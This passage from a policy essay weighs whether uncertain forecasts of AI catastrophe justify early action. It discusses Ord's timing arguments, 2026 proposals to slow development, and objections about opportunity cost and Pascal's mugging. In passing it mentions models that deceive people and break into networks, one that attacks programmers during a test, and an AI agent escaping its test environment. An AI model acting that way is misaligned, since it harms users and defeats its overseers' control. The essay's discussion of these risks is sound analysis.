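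Ord's March 2026 essay is useful here because he does not expect AI to transform the world soon. He forecasts when there will be AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He thinks a fair summary is that nobody knows.

Ord argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify delay. If experts put the chance of a nearby volcano erupting next year at 20%, a mayor cannot assume it will stay quiet just because that is also a credible outcome. He expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses will be left. That forecast could be wrong, but if it is right, a plan to wait for clarity will fail.

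A long wait before AI transforms the world would also make slow projects more valuable. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its value. He thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting such projects, and that governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early.

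### Which work to do early

The value of starting early depends on the kind of work. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord gives the best general reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and how to prevent it. Somebody could spend a decade making one kind of AI safe and then learn that another kind mattered more, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have been more effective.

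He sets four considerations against this:

- Course setting, which means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. The earlier people correct a mistake, the less work they waste.
- Self-improvement, such as training, which makes all later work better.
- Growth, such as raising money or recruiting people who then recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of this could produce a hundred hours of work later.
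- Serial depth, which is the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Extra builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

Ord guesses that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He is least sure about serial depth, the need to do some work in successive stages, because examples from business suggest that starting a couple of years ahead may be enough. He also warns that a movement can grow too fast, change its values or collapse.

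Ord's essay supports much of what Littman said about research. If nobody knows what AGI will look like, detailed technical work on it is likely to be misdirected. But that uncertainty is no reason to delay training researchers, building institutions or finding out how real the danger is. Ord also makes an exception for early technical research that helps with those aims.

Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to delay than it was in 2014. Ord was then thinking of a danger some 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work before people turned to specific risks. That decade ended in 2024. His median estimate is now 12 years away, and researchers can now study models that deceive people and break into networks.

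### Matching the response to the forecast

Measures against AI risk differ greatly in how much they depend on forecasts, and measurement, incident reporting and security depend on them least. Securing models against theft protects a company from ordinary criminals even if nobody ever builds AGI. When AISI tests how well a model can attack a network, defenders learn something they can use this year. If companies had to report incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, other developers could check their own tests for the same faults.

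Alignment research on current models depends on forecasts a little more. Some of it is useful immediately, because people have a reason to fix a model that attacks real programmers during a test, whatever comes later. The rest is useful only if the lessons carry over to more capable systems, which is the 15% in the calculation. If they don't, the research will have used some salaries and computing time that could have gone to other research.

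Restrictions on development need the most support from a forecast because they have the largest downsides. A ban on large training runs could delay new medicines and would give officials a lot of power over an industry. If a slowdown cost the world $1 trillion and had the same 0.075% effect, it would be worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeded about $1,300 trillion. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have to argue that its effect on the risk would be much larger than 0.075%.

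Restrictions can depend less on forecasts if they take effect only after a test finds a dangerous ability. A law could prohibit releasing a model that can take over a hardened network until its safeguards pass an independent test. If no such model appeared, the law would impose little burden. Legislators would still have to pass it before they knew whether they needed it, and it would work only if the tests could detect the ability.

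Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on unreliable risk estimates. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This is a good rule for deciding what to do first, but it would rule out some precautions that are worthwhile only if the risk is real. Most people who buy fire insurance never claim on it, but they are still sensible to buy it. A government that followed the rule strictly would have good security and good reporting, but it might have nothing ready if those were not enough.

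### Calls to slow development

In 2026, several people building advanced AI called for slower development, as did the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. In a July essay, described in Axios' *First look*, the nonprofit proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal that includes the United States and China. Companies would scale up slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their safety work.

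Anthropic has taken much more limited steps. In November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model to help improve later ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

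Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He is clearly right, which is another reason not to decide what to do based on a single forecast.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold. Some politicians want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

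Critics disagree about what is wrong with these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes harm more likely. But he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not expect it to be costly, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf's objection because they include mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations those agencies license.

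In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI risk, argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate and that by racing towards superintelligence it encourages others to race too. The six-week delay is short compared with the lead times involved, at about 4% of the time between ChatGPT's release and the passage of SB 53. Amodei calls it substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

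Those margins limit what one company or country can do alone. A delay until 2040 would need China's agreement, and China called the September proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. If so, a treaty would take a very long time to put in place, and diplomats would have to start working out how to verify one well before anyone knew whether it was needed.

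People who see no path to superintelligence have less reason than others to oppose a ban on it, because they don't expect to lose anything by it. They have more reason to oppose a general pause, which would also stop useful systems that companies know how to build. They might also fear that a vague definition of superintelligence would turn a ban into a general pause.

### Distraction and opportunity cost

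Some critics think talk of extinction is already doing harm by drawing attention away from surveillance, biased software and fraud. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument too. Its premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. Its conclusion is that present harms get less attention.

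Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this argument. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Attention to AI ethics had also held steady or grown. But this evidence predates the warnings of 2026, and it doesn't show how much attention present harms would have received without the concern about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept there may be some trade-offs.

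The objection about opportunity cost is harder to dismiss than the one about distraction. Even if total spending on AI safety grows, an official with a limited budget still has to choose what to fund. Richards and colleagues stress that legislatures can pass only a limited number of laws a year, and that rules designed for a distant danger may interfere with others. For instance, limits on releasing models openly might help contain a dangerous system but make it harder to prevent monopolies or inspect how models work.

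They also claim that prioritising extinction may weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms doesn't weaken protection against extinction. This holds only where the same work serves both purposes. Training people to resist scams by AI, for example, should also help against manipulation by more capable systems, and security and incident reporting serve both purposes better than most work. But a regulator who spends the whole budget on checking hiring software for bias has done almost nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment.

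Richards and colleagues want research on extinction risk to continue, but at a lower priority than climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely enough that societies spend little on preventing it. Still, astronomers track dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether it could change its path. NASA ran that test without waiting to find an asteroid headed for Earth.

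### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when a tiny chance of a vast loss dictates what people do. For example, a stranger says he will use magic to kill a million people unless you give him your wallet. You don't believe him, so he raises the number to a trillion, then higher. If you decide by multiplying the harm by its probability, he can always name a number big enough to make you hand over your wallet. Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI risk, which they compare to Pascal's wager. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs every other problem.

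The complaint is fair against anyone who argues that way, but it does not apply to the sum above, which counts only people alive today and gives a finite answer that can favour malaria prevention. A 0.075% chance, or about one in 1,300, is also not tiny by everyday standards. Homeowners insure against fires that are not much more likely in a given year.

The probability does look tiny for one researcher. If 10,000 people shared the work equally, each would have about a one in 13 million chance of preventing the disaster. But the same is true of one voter in a large election or one nurse in a national vaccination campaign, and people don't usually think they are falling for Pascal's mugging when they take part. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole and then ask whether one more person would add to it.

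With the sceptic's inputs, the chance for the whole programme falls to one in 400,000, and the charge becomes more plausible. It helps to ask whether evidence could change the number. The mugger offers no way to test his magic, but researchers can test whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. If the methods keep failing, a funder can lower the 15% and spend the money elsewhere.

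Richards and colleagues also ask why people who take the risk seriously don't want to outlaw AI chips or bomb data centres. Some do favour stopping AI development, but believing that the risk has a small probability does not commit anyone to that. A probability high enough to justify spending $100 million on testing can be far too low to justify a measure that would cost trillions or start a war.
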